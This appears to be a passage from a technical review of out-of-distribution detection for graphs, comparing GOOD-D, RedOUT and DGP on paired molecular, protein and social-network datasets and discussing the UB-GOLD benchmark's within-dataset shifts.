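The node-level score partly measures a graph's symmetry and size. In a ring of six identical atoms, such as benzene without its hydrogens, every atom has the same features and the same position. An atom's feature vector therefore matches the other five atoms' structure vectors exactly as well as its own, so the score is log 5, or 1.61, however common benzene was in training. A ring of 12 identical atoms gets log 11, or 2.40.

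### Ten pairs of datasets

To test GOOD-D, Liu, Ding and colleagues paired existing datasets from the same field and treated one dataset in each pair as ID and the other as OOD. Eight pairs contain molecules, one contains proteins and one contains social networks. GOOD-D trains on 90% of the ID graphs, and the test set contains the remaining 10% and an equal number of OOD graphs.

These pairs became the standard test, and *Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection via Test-Time Calibration with Dual Dynamic Dictionaries* (2025) still uses them. Scores have risen since, as the results of two other recent methods show.

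RedOUT, from Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy-Aware Test-Time Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection*, starts with a GNN already trained on ID graphs and leaves it unchanged. For each test graph, it arranges the nodes in a tree of nested groups, chosen to give a low structural entropy:

H = −Σ (g/V) log(v/v⁺)

The sum runs over every group below the root, including single nodes. For each group, g is the number of edges that leave it, v is the sum of its nodes' degrees, v⁺ is the same sum for the next larger group containing it, and V is the sum for the whole graph. For two triangles joined by one edge, H is 2.56 bits without any grouping and 1.70 bits with each triangle as a group. The lower value shows that the tree captures the graph's obvious structure. RedOUT trains a second encoder on these trees and scores each graph by a loss that compares its tree with the original network's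 representation.

*Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, DGP, that also keeps a trained GNN fixed. Two small networks assign new weights to the graph's edges. One learns weights that help to predict the class, and the other learns weights that make all classes look equally likely, so that it picks out what the ID classes have in common. DGP then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the pooled vectors to those of the training graphs. With a single cluster, this distance ranks vectors in the same order as a Gaussian density would, so each half of the score is similar to GPN's density estimate but simpler.

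The table gives AUROC in per cent. The two DGP columns differ in whether the fixed GNN learned its representations with GCL or SimGRACE.

| ID / OOD | GOOD-D | RedOUT | DGP, GCL | DGP, SimGRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZR / COX2 | 95.0 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| PTC-MR / MUTAG | 81.2 | 94.5 | 88.2 | 84.1 |
| AIDS / DHFR | 99.1 | 99.98 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| ENZYMES / PROTEINS | 61.8 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 74.3 |
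| IMDB-M / IMDB-B | 79.9 | 79.5 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Tox21 / SIDER | 66.5 | 71.7 | 86.0 | 76.4 |
| FreeSolv / ToxCast | 80.1 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 91.7 |
| BBBP / BACE | 82.9 | 92.6 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| ClinTox / LIPO | 69.2 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 78.8 |
| Esol / MUV | 91.5 | 95.0 | 89.5 | 95.1 |
| Mean | 80.7 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

RedOUT's clearest gain is on ClinTox and LIPO, where it beat GOOD-D by 17 points. DGP's clearest gain is on Tox21 and SIDER, where its GCL version reached 86.0%, compared with 71.3% for the best earlier method in the same paper. Its SimGRACE version scored almost 10 points lower on that pair of datasets, so the result depends heavily on how the fixed GNN was trained.

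Yang and colleagues report the best score on eight of the ten pairs, counting whichever version of their method did better on each pair. Each version alone beat every tested rival on six pairs, and RedOUT was not among those rivals. Their method also uses more information than GOOD-D or RedOUT, because it trains with the ID graphs' class labels and its validation set contains OOD graphs.

Some test sets are very small. BZR and COX2 supply 41 graphs each, and PTC-MR and MUTAG supply 35 each. An AUROC of 81% on 35 ID and 35 OOD graphs has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between methods on that pair are uninformative.

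### Unfamiliar molecules, or just another dataset?

Two collections of molecules can differ in many ways that have little to do with chemical novelty, such as typical size or the purpose for which someone assembled them. A detector can use any of these differences to separate the collections. Yang and colleagues' results for detectors designed for images and text suggest that some pairs are easy to separate. Those detectors averaged 49% over the ten pairs, which is close to guessing, but one of them scored 10.1% on AIDS and DHFR, and reversing its score would give 89.9%. None of these comparisons includes a detector that only counts atoms, which would be an obvious control.

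Conversely, a graph labelled OOD may resemble the in-distribution graphs. PROTEINS comes from research on telling enzymes from other proteins, so some of the proteins treated as OOD in the ENZYMES pair are enzymes. A method may score low on that pair partly because it sensibly treats those enzymes as in-distribution. Hou and colleagues make a similar point about IMDB-M and IMDB-B, which come from the same source, differ only in their labels and contain similar star-shaped and mesh-like patterns.

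The UB-GOLD benchmark tests the same methods on dataset pairs and on shifts within one dataset, so results on the two can be compared directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to compare 18 unsupervised methods on 35 datasets in *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Four of the datasets contain molecules with unusual biological activity, 11 treat one class as anomalous, ten are dataset pairs, and ten divide a single collection by molecular size, scaffold (core structure) or protein target.

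No method led on more than 12 of the 35 datasets. SIGNET, designed for anomaly detection, had the highest mean AUROC at 75.9%, while GOOD-D had 71.1%. Graphs from another dataset were generally easier to detect than graphs of a withheld class from the same dataset. Most methods got worse when OOD graphs contaminated the training data. These scores are upper limits, because Wang and colleagues tried up to 20 settings per method and dataset and kept the one that did best on the test set.

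The table gives AUROC in per cent for one dataset pair and five shifts within a collection. OCGTL is another anomaly detector. WL-SVM counts small structural patterns and fits a boundary around the training graphs, and GCL-SVM fits its boundary using learned vectors instead of counts.

| Test | GOOD-D | SIGNET | OCGTL | WL-SVM | GCL-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZR / COX2 | 95.2 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 49.8 | 79.0 |
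| HIV, size | 74.1 | 91.9 | 96.3 | 66.1 | 26.7 |
| IC50, size | 50.7 | 81.4 | 97.4 | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| EC50, scaffold | 58.3 | 74.7 | 94.2 | 86.0 | 31.3 |
| ZINC, scaffold | 56.4 | 59.2 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| IC50, protein target | 53.7 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 59.2 | 51.2 |

GOOD-D distinguished the two datasets in the pair almost perfectly but performed at about chance level on the size shift in IC50, a collection of drug-potency measurements. WL-SVM had the opposite results. A high score on a dataset pair is therefore poor evidence that a method will detect an unusual molecule from the same source.

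On the IC50 size shift, ten of the 18 methods scored below 50%. Sum pooling is a possible cause, since it can make a graph's size dominate its vector. If the OOD molecules are the smaller ones, a detector that scores larger molecules higher would rank the OOD molecules below the in-distribution ones.

Splitting one collection also leaves unclear what counts as unfamiliar. In the protein-target test, the graph contains the drug molecule but not the protein, so a familiar kind of molecule tested against a new protein counts as OOD even if nothing in its graph is unusual. Scores near 50% are hardly a failure in that case. Size and scaffold splits at least create differences in the graphs themselves, and *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses both, along with a split by assay.

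Graded tests are more informative. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) builds nine test sets of drug molecules bound to proteins, all from one database. One comes from the training distribution, one is a standard benchmark whose structural overlaps with the training data were removed, and seven each contain a protein family kept out of training. Before running the detector, the researchers measured how similar each test set was to the training data, so they could check whether the detector's scores followed that similarity.
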